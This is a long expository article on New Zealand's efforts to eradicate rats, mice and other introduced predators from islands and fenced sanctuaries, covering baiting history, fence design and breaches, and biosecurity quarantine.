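New Zealand's first recorded rat eradication was largely an accident. In 1959 people found hundreds of dead storm petrels on 1 ha Maria Island and blamed invading Norway rats. They scattered poison several times from 1960, and the rats disappeared at about that time. Towns and Broome note in their list of eradications that the baiting came after signs of rats had ceased, so the poison may not have killed them all.

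Staff poisoned rats on Titi Island between 1970 and 1975, aiming only to protect seabird colonies, and found six years later that they had removed every rat. Experts who met in 1976 thought there was only a remote chance of exterminating rats from an invaded island.

| Island | Year | Area | Rats removed | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Early 1960s | 1 ha | Norway | Bait scattered by hand |
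| Titi | 1970–75 | 32 ha | Norway | Bait laid by hand |
| Breaksea | 1988 | 170 ha | Norway | Bait stations |
| Ulva | 1992 | 259 ha | Norway | Bait stations |
| Kapiti | 1996 | 1,965 ha | Norway and kiore | Helicopters |
| Campbell | 2001 | 11,300 ha | Norway | Helicopters |

Satellite guidance made the jump in size from Ulva to Kapiti possible. Kapiti was seven times the size of any island where New Zealanders had previously tried to eradicate rats (Broome 2009, *Beyond Kapiti*), and Campbell was almost six times the size of Kapiti. Each operation also trained people for the next. It helped that New Zealand's agricultural pilots already had years of practice spreading fertiliser with similar equipment.

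New Zealand has not cleared a larger island since 2001. Its specialists have worked on larger ones abroad, including Macquarie Island (12,800 ha) and South Georgia, but at home they turned to islands with several pest species or human residents. On Rangitoto and Motutapu, two joined islands near Auckland, they removed eleven mammal species in two campaigns, eight of them in the second.

### What New Zealand was attempting in 2025 and 2026

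Auckland Island covers 46,000 ha, four times the area of Campbell. Russell and Broome judged in 2016 that existing methods could work on perhaps 20,000 ha before transport and cost made a project impractical. Two drops at the standard 8 kg/ha would take about 740 tonnes of bait. The department plans to use about 500 tonnes by spreading it at 4 kg/ha, and to bait in summer because winter days that far south are too short. Its trials suggest that both changes will work, but nobody has tested them on mice at this scale, and spreading less bait per hectare leaves less room for error.

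The work would take eight years and cost an estimated NZ$78 million, and it has not begun because the Department of Conservation is still raising the money. Its *Three prime New Zealand islands join global restoration campaign* (2025) put the combined cost of restoring Auckland Island, Stewart Island and the Chatham Islands at $202 million. By February 2025 the government had invested $54 million and donors had given $11.5 million, leaving about $137 million to raise. A project this large needs secure funding throughout. If the money ran out between the first and second bait drops, for example, the mice could recover and the team might have to start again.

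On Stewart Island, the Department of Conservation and Zero Invasive Predators, a company that develops ways of removing predators from large areas, dropped 1080 over about 40,000 ha in August 2025. The main aim was to control predators to save the pukunui, or southern New Zealand dotterel, a shorebird whose population had fallen to 105. Within that area, the company tried to eradicate all three rat species from 6,500 ha. The department's *Notification about predator control on Rakiura/Stewart Island* explains that the trial added another round of harmless bait, to accustom rats to eating it, then another round of poison and an intensive search. Rats could walk back in afterwards, so the trial could test only whether the method killed them all.

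The first results for cats were good but showed how hard it is to remove every one. Forest & Bird's *Rakiura Predator Control Success Gives Hope For Future Kākāpō Return* reports that cameras detected no cats after the end of August, but trappers still caught three.

A smaller project is under way in the Chatham Islands, where the government granted about $1.2 million in August 2026 to remove feral cats from Pitt Island, according to the Department of Conservation's *$1.7 million for Chatham Islands from DOC Community Fund* (2026).

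### Success rates

Attempts to eradicate mice had mixed results through the 1990s, and Russell and Broome note that they historically succeeded much less often than attempts to eradicate rats. Rat eradications sometimes failed too. On Coppermine Island in 1992, managers testing how few bait stations they could use failed to remove the kiore (Pacific rats), but later succeeded by dropping bait from the air.

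Attempts to clear mice have become more successful. By the late 2010s, managers had made 36 attempts on New Zealand islands larger than 1 ha, and 28 (78%) had succeeded. Operations that followed the current guidelines had succeeded more than 90% of the time. But mice had since reinvaded seven of the 28 cleared islands, so the success rate does not measure the chance that an island will still be free of mice ten years later.

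For rats, the recent evidence is encouraging but less systematic. All eight projects from 1996 to 2007 that Broome describes succeeded at the first attempt, and together cleared more than 23,000 ha. But Broome chose these projects for their significance, so they can't be used to estimate a general success rate. Nearly all of this evidence comes from poisoning campaigns. The Department of Conservation reports that a traps-only trial on Waiheke Island, near Auckland, failed to reach zero rats despite great effort.

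### Why mice are the usual failure

Mice range over much less ground than rats. On Saddle Island, researchers measured home ranges as small as 0.15 ha, roughly a circle 44 m across. A range that small can fit between bait stations on a 50 m grid without including one. In 1989 a team on Mokoia Island used that spacing to target Norway rats, and mice appeared after the rats had gone. Mice also feed lightly and erratically, and may nibble at a new food for several nights before eating much of it.

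Mice can be hard to detect where there are ship rats, because they move around less and leave fewer signs. They also meet less bait, and when the rats die, the surviving mice have more food and fewer enemies. The team that cleared Great Mercury Island in 2014 had no confirmed evidence of mice but baited to the mouse standard. Assuming from the start that mice are present is cheaper than discovering them after the helicopters have left.

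### Maungatautari

Fenced sanctuaries usually try to remove all their mammals at once, partly because removing only some would leave others to multiply. Speedy, Day and Innes (2007), in *Pest Eradication Technology*, report attempts to eradicate up to 15 mammal species behind fences, including deer, pigs, possums and rodents. Some sites removed every species, but one or more remained at others.

At Maungatautari, the managers first built two enclosures, of 35 ha and 65 ha, in 2004. They removed every introduced mammal from these, including mice, to test whether the method would work on the whole mountain. After completing the outer fence in 2006, they poisoned and trapped throughout the main area. This removed the larger mammals, but mice came back, and their numbers rose sharply after the managers stopped controlling them in February 2012.

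The two enclosures have stayed largely free of mice, apart from some short-lived reinvasions. The trial therefore showed that people could remove mice from a small fenced forest, but it was a misleading guide to whether they could clear the mountain. The main area is more than 50 times the size of the larger enclosure, so a few mice there have far more places to breed before anyone finds them.

Researchers later used two fenced areas at Maungatautari to measure the effects of the mice. Between 2011 and 2016, they removed mice from one and let them increase in the other. Where mice were abundant, there were fewer and smaller beetles, spiders, earthworms and wētā. The researchers found no significant effect on tree seedlings, and they recorded only one visit by a mouse in more than 400 hours of filming at six birds' nests. Accepting mice may be reasonable in a sanctuary meant mainly to protect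 forest birds, but mice do more harm to lizards and insects. On Mana Island, numbers of a rare skink rose after managers eradicated mice.

Tolerating mice also makes rats harder to detect. Mice take the bait from rat traps without setting them off and cover footprint cards with their own tracks. In 2012 they delayed the discovery of a Norway rat on Waikawa Island, and by the time staff realised it was there, the number of shore plovers, a critically endangered bird, had fallen sharply.

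### Harm to other animals and objections to poison

Brodifacoum also kills birds. Some eat the pellets, and others eat poisoned rodents. After the drop on Stanley Island, people found five dead saddlebacks and a dead morepork, a native owl. On Red Mercury Island, blackbirds still had traces of the poison in their livers eight months after the baiting.

Before the Kapiti operation, some residents, an outdoor club and an environmental group objected that the poison was persistent and indiscriminate and would kill many weka, a flightless rail. The department moved 243 weka and 66 robins off the island before the drop, which the regional council allowed on condition that scientists monitored the wildlife. Weka numbers fell, as the objectors had predicted. Estimated losses reached 5% among kiwi and 20% among kākā, a forest parrot, although some of the missing kākā may have flown elsewhere.

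But the survivors did well without rats. Within two years the number of saddleback pairs had risen by 120%, and within three years people were encountering weka as often as before. Surveys found no measurable effect on coastal fish. The birds' recovery is good evidence that poison can benefit a population even when it kills many of its members, if enough survive to breed.

Managers cannot take that chance with the rarest species. Before clearing kiore from Whenua Hou in 1998, they moved the island's kākāpō elsewhere and held about 400 short-tailed bats in captivity. They could not safely keep enough of the island's fernbirds, so they left 37 ha of fernbird habitat out of the aerial bait drop. Rats could have survived in an unbaited area, so managers filled it with bait stations that fernbirds were reluctant to enter. They also cleared a nearby island to give the fernbirds a second home.

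The dispute over the Brook Waimārama Sanctuary, a fenced valley in Nelson, was partly about who should have a say in the use of poison there. In 2017 a residents' group asked the High Court to stop the sanctuary from dropping the poison brodifacoum. The group feared for the valley's streams and argued that the government had acted unlawfully when it exempted such drops from the usual consent under environmental law. The government justified the exemption on the grounds that other laws already controlled the poison. The court ruled against the residents, and the drops went ahead that spring.

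The sanctuary is now one of the main refuges of the orange-fronted parakeet, of which only about 450 to 500 remain, according to the Department of Conservation's *No rats!* (2026). That is a strong argument for having removed the predators, but it does not settle the residents' complaint that they had lost the kind of hearing objectors on Kapiti had received.

Hunters on Stewart Island object for a different reason, because they value the introduced white-tailed deer. The Department of Conservation's *New research on 1080 bait impact on Rakiura deer* (2026) describes a study in which 242 cameras recorded deer before and after the August 2025 bait drop. Detections fell by 97% where the bait was standard and by 75% where it contained a deer repellent. The president of the Rakiura Whitetail Trust responded that the island must keep a viable herd.

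The department replied that most of the island's deer lived outside the baited area and that numbers inside would recover in three to four years. That is a reasonable defence of a single operation, but not of an eradication across the whole island, which would leave no untreated land for deer to return from. The department has promised to work with the hunters on a solution.

A more selective poison would answer some of these objections. Norbormide, which targets rats, is now under regulatory review after 15 years of development. A paste form worked in trials against Norway and ship rats, but its developers still need a solid bait that ship rats will eat.

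## Building a fence and repairing its breaches

On the mainland, managers finish the fence before they poison the animals inside it, and from then on it has to stop every mammal from a mouse to a deer. Current designs do this well while intact, but trees, floods, rust and people keep making holes in the fences.

### The parts of a fence

A typical New Zealand fence is about 2 m high, with fine steel mesh over wooden posts and wires, a mesh skirt at the bottom and a steel hood at the top. Day and MacGibbon (2007), in *Multiple-Species Exclusion Fencing and Technology for Mainland Sites*, describe how they developed this design. Both worked for Xcluder, the company that sells the fence, so they had an interest in good results.

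The mesh has to stop mice. In tests, every young mouse and 71% of adults got through holes 10 mm square, and the narrowest gap any mouse passed through was 7.1 mm wide. Builders therefore use stainless steel mesh with holes 6 mm by 25 mm, and no other gap in the fence can be wider than 6 mm. The holes also have to stay that size. Mice got back into Zealandia because some holes in its woven mesh were too wide. Xcluder's fences use welded mesh instead.

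To stop animals digging under the fence, builders lay a skirt of mesh at least 300 mm wide along its outer side. They lay the mesh flat, pin it down and cover it with soil. Animals in the trials dug against the fence, hit the mesh and tried a little further out. They could have tunnelled under the skirt by starting beyond its edge, but none started more than 250 mm from the fence. Burying mesh vertically works less well, since rabbits easily dug under a metre of it. Rats did get past the skirt when a log lay along its outer edge, by digging down beside the log and coming up on the other side.

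The hood is a sheet of smooth steel that sticks out 330 mm from the top of the fence, and its outer edge curls into a gutter. Animals can climb the mesh as far as the hood, but they cannot reach around it or grip it. Cats can jump 1.8 m from the ground, so the fence has to be taller than that.

Because the hood faces outward, an animal inside can still climb out. Young and VanderWerf (2024), in *A review of predator exclusion fencing to create mainland islands in Hawaiʻi*, report that cats left nine of 11 newly fenced sites this way.

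Gates and streams are harder to seal. Vehicle and pedestrian gates have two sets of doors, so one can stay shut while the other is open, and some have alarms that alert staff to a door left open. Streams run through water gates or grated culverts. Young and VanderWerf write that several New Zealand managers consider culverts the likeliest place for a breach, so Hawaii's planners routed their fences to avoid them where they could. At Kaʻena Point on Oʻahu, the builders believed that a culvert from the 1940s was blocked. Footprint cards later showed rodents concentrated around it, and staff found an opening and fitted a grate.

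### Tests on captive animals

Day and MacGibbon caught wild animals and put them in eight-sided pens about 12 m across, with the outer face of the fence turned inward. They used smaller pens for mice and rats. They left some animals alone for up to three weeks with food and shelter, and watched others from a tower for at least three hours. In the hardest test, a handler stayed in the pen while the animal tried to get away.

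They compared three designs. One was an electric fence. Another had a band of smooth steel with loose plastic netting above it, which sagged under a climbing cat. The third was the hooded fence. The table shows how many animals each design held, for the five species that beat the electric fence:

| Animal | Electric fence | Steel and netting | Hooded fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 8 of 13 | 30 of 30 | 167 of 167 |
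| Ship rat | 2 of 5 | 22 of 22 | 87 of 87 |
| Stoat | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Possum | 13 of 25 | 30 of 30 | 42 of 42 |
| Cat | 1 of 13 | 45 of 45 | 58 of 58 |

An electric fence works only if a shock deters the animal. Three of the four stoats ran through the wires between pulses, which were about a second apart. One possum received 42 shocks before it got around the outside of the wires. The animals physically cannot get past the other two designs, which need no power supply.

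The perfect scores are strong evidence that the fences stop mice and cats, but weak evidence that they stop stoats. Only two stoats were tested on the hooded fence, and even if half of all stoats could get past it, both would fail a quarter of the time. Day and MacGibbon accept that some samples were small and give more weight to the record of 18 fences in use. Pests had got into nine of those sites, each time through a known fault or around the open end of a peninsula fence. Length seems to matter a great deal, since eight of the ten fences longer than 1 km had let pests in, compared with one of the eight shorter ones.

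In the trials, animals ran along the base of the fence until it changed direction, and they made more than three quarters of their escape attempts at corners. In right-angled corners, stoats, possums and cats got past a 600 mm band of steel by jumping from one side of the corner to the other. Wide corners are therefore safer. Many animals also learned by trial and error, so a design that works at first may fail within a month.

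### How quickly animals find a gap

About a year after the Maungatautari fence was completed, the NZ Herald reported that branches falling in storms had caused minor breaches and that staff had found a single rat print inside. The managers also knew that many predators were patrolling the outside, but they had no estimate of how long they had to close a hole.

Connolly, Day and King (2009, *Estimating the potential for reinvasion by mammalian pests through pest-exclusion fencing*) filmed animals along the outside of the Maungatautari fence in summer and winter, at simulated breaches that imitated either a fallen tree or a hole scoured by a flood. Some sites faced forest and others faced pasture. The thesis on which the paper is based, *The Potential for Re-Invasion by Mammalian Pests at Maungatautari Ecological Island* (Connolly, 2008), gives the counts.

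The cameras recorded 788 sightings in summer and 428 in winter, and rodents accounted for much of the difference. Rabbits appeared more often beside pasture, but otherwise neither the habitat nor the type of breach significantly affected the number of sightings. More than 95% of sightings of animals other than rabbits and hares were at night.

Within 24 hours, animals found 95% of the simulated breaches in summer and 92.5% in winter. Not all of them entered, but they did so more readily in summer. Rodents were the most likely to enter. The cameras recorded very few mustelids, but those that came to a breach almost always went through. Over seven days, more species found the breaches, and every species was willing to enter.

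The researchers used these observations to model the chance that at least one pest enters through a breach within 24 hours. Predator Free NZ's *What's happening up in the hood?* gives the results as 99% in summer and 85% in winter. The summer estimate is too high if animals find only 95% of breaches in that time, because they have to find a breach before they can use it. Either way, a breach left open for 24 hours in summer will almost certainly let a pest in.

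These numbers come from artificial holes in a fence on one mountain. A site with fewer animals outside would have longer to respond to a breach. Connolly thought the study probably underestimated the threat from ship rats, because the rats spent more time in the fence's hood than at its base.

### Entry risk and repair time

The 24-hour estimates can be turned into a rough guide to how fast a repair has to be. If *p* is the chance of an entry in 24 hours and the risk is constant, the chance of at least one entry in *t* hours is:

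1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/24)

| Time until repair | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 9% | 4% |
| 90 minutes | 25% | 11% |
| 3 hours | 44% | 21% |
| 6 hours | 68% | 38% |
| 12 hours | 90% | 61% |
| 24 hours | 99% | 85% |

A crew would have to close the hole within about 16 minutes to keep the summer risk below 5%, which nobody can do reliably along 47 km of fence on a mountain.

The risk is not constant, because nearly all the animals come at night. If the whole summer risk falls within nine hours of darkness, a hole left open for three of those hours has a 78% chance of letting an animal in, while one that opens and closes in daylight has almost none. Young and VanderWerf's summary of the breach study supports this. It reports that 90% of rodents exploit a ground-level hole within six hours, particularly at night, which is well above the 68% in the table. A rough patch before dusk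 therefore protects the sanctuary better than a proper repair the next morning.

Young and VanderWerf conclude that managers can hardly ever find and close a hole quickly enough to keep a rodent out. Day and MacGibbon are more optimistic. Over three years at Maungatautari, they counted 12 serious incidents: ten fallen trees, an open vehicle gate and a jammed water gate. Animals got in three times, and each time staff had taken between 6 and 24 hours to repair the fence. When staff responded to the alarm within three hours, nobody detected an animal inside.

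That is encouraging, but the numbers are small. At most nine of the 12 repairs can have been that fast. At the risks in the table, nine gaps open for three hours each would lead to about two entries in winter or four in summer. Some animals could have entered unnoticed, and some could have left again.

*Behaviour of invader ship rats behind fences at Maungatautari* describes a 2006 experiment in which Innes, Watts and colleagues fitted six adult male ship rats with radio transmitters and released them one at a time inside a pest-free enclosure, next to their home ranges outside. Four jumped back over the fence, two of them within a day. Poison killed the other two after 8 and 31 days. Only three of the six left footprints in the tracking tunnels, which stood 50 m apart.

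So a rat that gets in doesn't always stay, and tracking cards with no prints don't prove that nothing got in. But these rats were all males with a home range just over the fence. A pregnant female, or a young rat looking for somewhere to live, might have less reason to leave.

### Rats in the hood

The hood keeps rats from climbing over the fence, but its gutter also gives them a sheltered path along the outside. Connolly and colleagues found that rats travelled and foraged in the gutter much more than on the ground. Wētā gather there, so the rats can feed as they go. A rat that uses this path every night will soon come across a place where a tree has crushed the hood.

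Predator Free NZ describes a trial in which Bridgette Farnworth and three colleagues used light to try to drive ship rats out of the hood of the outer fence at Maungatautari. In the summer of 2015–16, they set up 15 stations along the fence. At different times, each station had a lit lamp under the hood, an unlit lamp or no lamp. Over a combined 131 nights of recording, they saw ship rats in the hood 42 times. Fifteen sightings were at lit lamps, 16 at unlit lamps and 11 where there was no lamp, so the light made no measurable difference.

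In an earlier experiment with captive ship rats, light cut their visits by 53%. But those lamps lit 2.3 m², while the lit area in the hood was only 0.028 m², a patch a rat could run through in under five seconds. Leaving the hood to avoid the light would also have exposed the rats to the cats that patrol the base. The trial shows that small, widely spaced lamps don't work. Lighting a long stretch of fence might work, but it would need far more equipment.

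Unlike Connolly, Farnworth's team found more rats beside forest than beside pasture. They suggest building new fences next to pasture and keeping a strip of open ground outside existing ones. They add that managers can take advantage of the rats' habit by putting traps or poison on the inner lip of the hood.

The first three fences in Hawaii used the New Zealand design, but the other 15 built or planned there have a hood with no curled lip. This hood is cheaper to make, adds a little height, and doesn't collect the water that speeds up rust. Rats still get into sites with the new hood, often through faults in the skirt, so the Hawaiian record doesn't show how much the change has helped.

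### The breaches at Zealandia and the flood at Orokonui

In October 2020 someone cut a hole in Zealandia's fence, apparently with a power tool. The hole was about 15 cm high and 10 cm wide, large enough for a rat or a stoat. Scoop published the sanctuary's statement as *Rare And Threatened Species Put At Risk By Vandalism Of Zealandia’s Fence*. A local person found the hole. The fence line is a popular walking track, and a phone number for reporting damage is posted at many points along it.

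Staff checked the fence very often but could not establish when the hole had appeared. They thought the vandal had most likely made it during the weekend. At the winter rate from Maungatautari, a hole left open for 48 hours has a 98% chance of letting something in. The rate at the edge of a city may be very different, but the staff were right to assume that something had got in. They set lines of traps and cameras, told the police and began considering security cameras for the fence.

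The weasel found in August 2024 is harder to explain because nobody found a hole. 1News' *Dead weasel found inside Zealandia wildlife sanctuary* (2024) reports that staff found it dead in a trap on 1 August, the fourth weasel in six years. The chief executive, Danielle Shanahan, said that a weasel can get through a hole slightly bigger than a thumb, and that a falcon might also have dropped it inside. With no known entry point to search around, rangers checked the fence and put out more traps and cameras.

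In May 2025 a tree fell on Zealandia's fence during a storm. Staff set traps and detection devices near the damage. On a Saturday in early June, a visitor noticed a freshly killed weasel in one of the traps. Rangers caught another in the same trap the next day, a third elsewhere on the Monday and a fourth on the Tuesday, according to RNZ's *Bodies of four weasels found inside Zealandia eco-sanctuary* (2025). The final count was five, whereas earlier weasels had all arrived alone.

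The staff's evidence partly counts against the obvious explanation, the fallen tree. They thought the weasels had not been inside for long, because the bodies were fresh, someone had recently checked the traps, and the devices near the damage had recorded no weasels. If so, the weasels probably came in some time after the storm, perhaps through another hole. But a few weeks without a catch is weak evidence that there were no weasels. RNZ's *Zealandia celebrates once again being weasel-free* (2025) explains that weasels can be too light to set off a trap adjusted for rats and stoats.

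Staff and volunteers spent hundreds of hours on the response, rechecking the fence, rebaiting the traps and adding trail cameras. In August the sanctuary said it was confident the weasels were gone, after a dog trained to find mustelids searched key parts of the valley for two days. The staff never found out how the five weasels got in.

At Orokonui, a ring-fenced sanctuary near Dunedin, more than 200 mm of rain fell in four days in July 2026. The fence survived, but the water damaged monitoring tracks and cut deep channels in the road beside the fence, so staff could no longer easily drive around the boundary. The Otago Daily Times' *Flood damages ecosanctuary* (2026) put the damage at NZ$10,000, money the sanctuary would have to take from other work.

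No predator could get in through that damage, but it still raised the risk. If a broken road adds three hours to a 90-minute repair, the winter risk in the worked example rises from 11% to 30%. Storms that wash out the road are also the most likely to bring down trees. Delays are a concern at Orokonui because stoats established themselves inside the fence for almost a year in 2015.

### Inspections, alarms and fallen trees

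At Maungatautari, volunteers used to check the whole fence every day. A daily check can leave a hole open for nearly 24 hours, so the sanctuary installed a surveillance wire. The wire divides the fence into 37 sectors of about 1.3 km, and a signal from one shows staff roughly where to go. In Waikato Regional Council's *Building a sanctuary*, the person who looks after the fence says the response time is 90 minutes. Staff also get a report on the fence every morning.

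Nine or ten big trees fall on the fence each year. The keeper cuts back the bush and removes large dead trees before they can hit it. Twenty-three landowners have land bordering the fence, and after a major storm any of them would help with a tractor or digger. The crew also depends on their goodwill because it has to cross private land to reach a breach.

The average response time is a poor guide to the worst nights. The fence has about 110 callouts a year, but 12 once came in a single night, and one crew cannot reach 12 places in 90 minutes. The keeper says, "I used to like stormy nights, now I dread them."

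If a tree breaks through the fence, staff set traps and bait stations and monitor the area intensively for six weeks. After the experiment with radio-tagged rats, Innes and colleagues had recommended concentrating on the first 100 m around the breach for three days, then searching further out for a week or two. They also advised setting traps on top of the fence, where all six rats had travelled. Monitoring for six weeks makes sense because one of those rats lived inside the fence for a month.

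Innes reports that in the year to mid-2023, staff answered 110 callouts, mammals came through the fence 17 times, and staff dealt with 22 incursions. There had been 129 callouts the year before. The 17 entries were 15% of the callouts, but this percentage does not test the worked example, because a callout does not always mean there is a hole. There were also more incursions than known entries, so either some animals came through the same hole or some came in where nobody found one.

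Staff trapped 80 ship rats, 16 weasels and a few other animals inside the fence between 2008 and 2018. As far as anyone knows, none of the rats reached the interior of the sanctuary. This suggests prompt repair and trapping near the fence can work even though animals keep getting through.

### Corrosion and the Hawaiian fences

Rust makes holes more slowly than falling trees do, but it can affect kilometres of fence at once. In 1994 the Department of Conservation warned fence builders that corrosion was a major maintenance cost and contributed heavily to breaches. The best evidence of how it happens comes from Hawaii, which completed 12 predator fences between 2011 and 2023. Young and VanderWerf found maintenance problems at 11 of them. Most of the problems appeared within a year of completion and nearly all within two, so they came mainly from errors in design and materials rather than from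 age.

The most common avoidable mistake was to use steel that corrodes too easily, as at Kuaokala. At the other three sites below, the damage came from contact between different metals or from acid in the ground:

- **Kuaokala.** The builders used galvanised steel instead of stainless. The site is almost 1 km from the sea and over 500 m up, but strong winds carried salt spray up the slope, and the mesh on the windward side failed completely within two years.
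- **Kaʻena Point.** A galvanised hood touched stainless mesh, and the electrical reaction between the two metals badly corroded the hood within two years. Daily heating and cooling also made the aluminium rivets brittle until their heads popped off.
- **Honouliuli.** Salty mud produced sulphuric acid, which ate through the stainless steel skirt in the first year.
- **James Campbell refuge.** Rainwater on limestone produced a weaker acid that also attacked the skirt, and rodents tunnelled under it where the soil was sandy. Staff covered the mesh with cement on the limestone and widened the skirt from 30 cm to 80 cm in the sand.

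Honouliuli offers something close to a controlled test of how a damaged skirt affects incursions. While the skirt was corroded, a mongoose got in every 4 to 17 days. After staff replaced it, no more mongooses got in, although they could still have walked around the fence's open ends.

Other faults were types that New Zealand's managers know well. A tree hit one hood, a gate latch did not close by itself, flood debris blocked a culvert, and pigs rooted up the edge of a skirt.

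Hawaii's managers were slower to find such faults. Most inspected their fences four times a year or when they happened to be there, and none had remote break alarms, so a hole could stay open for three months. At the worst ring-fenced site that rats had not fully reinvaded, 3.75 rats a year got in, but at Nihoku, on Kauaʻi, managers recorded only one rat in seven years. Nihoku's fence is all stainless steel and only about 600 m long. Good materials and a short boundary can evidently make up for infrequent inspections at some sites.

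Alarms would not have solved every fence problem in Hawaii, because a wire that registers a falling tree may not detect a skirt rusting under the soil, which someone has to dig up and inspect. One of the newest fences, at Kīlauea Point on Kauaʻi, has seven cameras at its ends, gates and cliffs, with software that picks out pictures of animals and emails them to staff. The cameras help where managers already expect trouble. For the rest of the fence, Young and VanderWerf advise builders to test the soil or see how a few panels weather on the site before ordering the steel.

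## Stopping predators from being carried in

Water and fences stop animals that travel by themselves, but they can't stop a mouse in a box of food that someone unloads on the beach or drives through the gate. To keep those animals out, managers need everyone who enters, including their own staff, to check what they bring.

### Recorded routes

In about a dozen of the 42 rodent incursions that Russell and Clout list, the animal came in stores or equipment or got off a boat near the shore. They include:

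| Island | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Snares | 1950s | A rat jumped ashore from a boat while scientists were landing |
| Mangere | 1970s | Equipment landed from a dinghy contained a female mouse and her nest of young |
| Raoul | 1972 | A pregnant mouse came ashore in stores, and someone killed her |
| Mana | 1974–75 | A Norway rat came ashore in hay bales, and someone killed it |
| Pitt | 1996–97 | A rat swam from a moored fishing boat |
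| Ulva | 1999 | A rat swam from a moored yacht and died in a trap |

On Mangere and Raoul, a single load contained enough mice to found a population, although neither did.

Mice often stow away. The Department of Conservation recorded 24 cases of mice reaching islands in cargo between January 2010 and June 2017, about three a year nationwide. People caught two more on boats before they landed. Mice have turned up in visitors' day packs, in kayaks, and in a nest inside the flotation under a dinghy's seat.

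Conservation staff and scientists carry rodents too. Russell and colleagues record rats on three of the department's vessels between 1995 and 2003 and a ship rat on a scientific vessel off Resolution Island in 1949. The people who look after a refuge visit it often and bring a lot of equipment, so exempting them from the checks would leave a major route for rodents unchecked.

Many of the rats that reach New Zealand's inshore islands could have swum there, so we can't easily tell how often people bring them. St Paul Island, off Alaska, is too remote for rats to swim to. Staff there found nine Norway rats in the first 13 years of monitoring, or about two every three years. All six that they trapped were males, which could not have founded a population alone.

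The main route to an island differs by species. *Treasure Islands* (Bassett, Cook and colleagues, 2016) reviewed intercepted incursions in the Hauraki Gulf and attributed all the mice to boats, all the stoats to swimming, and the Norway rats to both. If this is right, checking luggage is the main defence against mice but does almost nothing to stop stoats.

Some mice, however, may swim to islands. During a mouse plague in 2009, a fisherman saw several in Lake Monowai, 600 m from shore. Mice also returned to Pomona and Rona, islands 500 m and 600 m from the shore of Lake Manapouri, within ten years of being eradicated. They probably swam or drifted there on flood debris when heavy crops of beech seed had made mice abundant on the mainland, and quarantine could not have stopped them.

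On the mainland, people can also bring animals in by road, which is one possible explanation for some of the arrivals at Tawharanui.

### Checks at departure, in transit and on arrival

Russell and Clout recommend quarantine at the point of departure, during transport and on the island, because people have found rodents at all three.

Before departure, staff check and pack cargo in a store that rodents cannot enter, such as the one at the mainland ranger station that serves Maud Island. They use containers with no opening of 6 mm or more, about the same limit as for a fence. Lids and doors have to stay shut when not in use. Managers can reduce the risk further by controlling rodents around the port and leaving tents and tools on the island so there is less to carry.

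During transit, crews keep traps or poison on board and close the hatches. In the Hauraki Gulf, handlers also take rodent-detecting dogs onto freight and passenger vessels. The dogs attract useful publicity, but they and their handlers need specialised training, and the dogs are expensive to keep.

On arrival, staff unpack in a closed room so that a mouse that jumps out of a box cannot reach the forest. They keep detection devices running permanently and have equipment ready in case they find signs of an intruder.

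Each stage can catch what the previous one missed. In 1992, for example, a female mouse hidden in stores packed for Mana Island was killed on the boat. If each of three checks missed one stowaway in five, and the misses were independent, one in 125 would get through all three.

In practice the misses are often related, because a person who skips one check is likely to skip the others. On Maud Island, for example, the department restricted landing, kept staff all year and regularly checked traps for stoats and rats. In October 2013 someone caught a mouse in the visitor accommodation. Mice had already spread across the island, and the ages of the ones staff caught suggested that the first had arrived about a year earlier.

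Independent reviewers found that some staff who visited regularly had bypassed the quarantine rules. Neither the island nor the ranger's boat had devices that could catch or detect mice, and the ranger pulled the boat up onto a slipway on the island when it was not in use. The reviewers could not establish how the mice had arrived.

The department made the recommended changes before it cleared the island in 2014, but mice invaded again in 2018. The island's rewritten biosecurity plan gives rangers more authority to enforce the rules, which addresses one of the problems the reviewers found.

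### What the law requires

The rules for the Hauraki Gulf are a good example of which precautions are compulsory and which are only advice. Auckland Council's *Te Rohe Āta Whakahaere o Tīkapa Moana / Hauraki Gulf Controlled Area*, part of the council's regional pest plan, contains these rules:

- Nobody may move mice, possums, mustelids or other listed pests to or within the area.
- Commercial operators who carry goods or people to the islands must hold a Pest Free Warrant, which certifies that they take precautions against pests.
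- Anyone who wants to move a building to an island, or between islands, must give the council ten working days' notice and get its approval after an inspection.
- Nobody may bring a cat within 200 m of a cat-free island.

Breaking any of these rules is an offence under the Biosecurity Act. Anyone with goods that could harbour pests must also allow an inspection if the council orders one. Ferry companies help enforce the rule on buildings. SeaLink's *Treasure Islands* warns customers that they may be refused travel if they reach the terminal without approval.

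Private boats do not need a warrant. In 2011 the Auckland region had an estimated 13,500 yachts, launches and other personal craft, plus 75,000 dinghies, canoes and other small craft. Landing a mouse from one of these boats breaks the rule against moving pests, and an owner may do so unknowingly because a mouse can easily go unnoticed. Checking the boat beforehand is generally only advised, not required. *Shut Down the Pest Pathway* asks boat owners to inspect their belongings, clean their boats and gear, and seal their food.

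Mooring near an island is also a risk, even if nobody lands. Project Janszoon's *How you can help*, a page of advice for visitors to Abel Tasman National Park, warns that rats and mice can swim ashore from boats moored nearby. The 200 m limit for cats would be too short for Norway rats, which can swim a kilometre. A stricter approach is to remove infested boats. Two ships with rats on board have had to leave the harbour at St Paul, and the owners of a fish-processing vessel had to put it in dry dock to get rid of a breeding population of rats.

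### What DNA shows about where mice came from

If mice appear on an island after an eradication, managers need to know whether they survived the baiting or arrived later, either by getting past quarantine or by swimming.

Florian Pichlmueller and colleagues studied the re-invasion of offshore refuges by mice, using DNA from 316 mice caught at 12 places in the north of the South Island over about a decade. They worked with the Department of Conservation, and volunteers helped catch mainland mice for comparison. The University of Auckland's *Tracking re-invasion of mice on offshore havens* (2020) describes the work.

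The researchers examined ten microsatellites, short repeated stretches of DNA that vary in length between individuals, and used charts called GenePlots to show how similar mice from different places were. The method works because island populations become genetically distinctive over time. Mice that had lived for generations on islands only a few kilometres offshore had little genetic variety, while mainland mice had mixed so much that they were similar across tens of kilometres.

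Mice invaded three refuges, Maud in 2013 and Tonga and Adele, off Abel Tasman, in 2015. They resembled the mice on the adjacent mainland, so they were probably newcomers rather than survivors. The University of Auckland reports that perhaps only one pregnant female reached each of Maud and Tonga, while many more mice reached Adele in a short time.

The evidence shows that the mice came from the mainland, but it cannot identify a particular wharf or beach because mainland mice are so similar over long distances. An earlier DNA analysis of the Maud mice could not find their exact origin either. Pichlmueller's statement that the results showed "unequivocally" where the mice had come from is therefore true only of the mainland in general.

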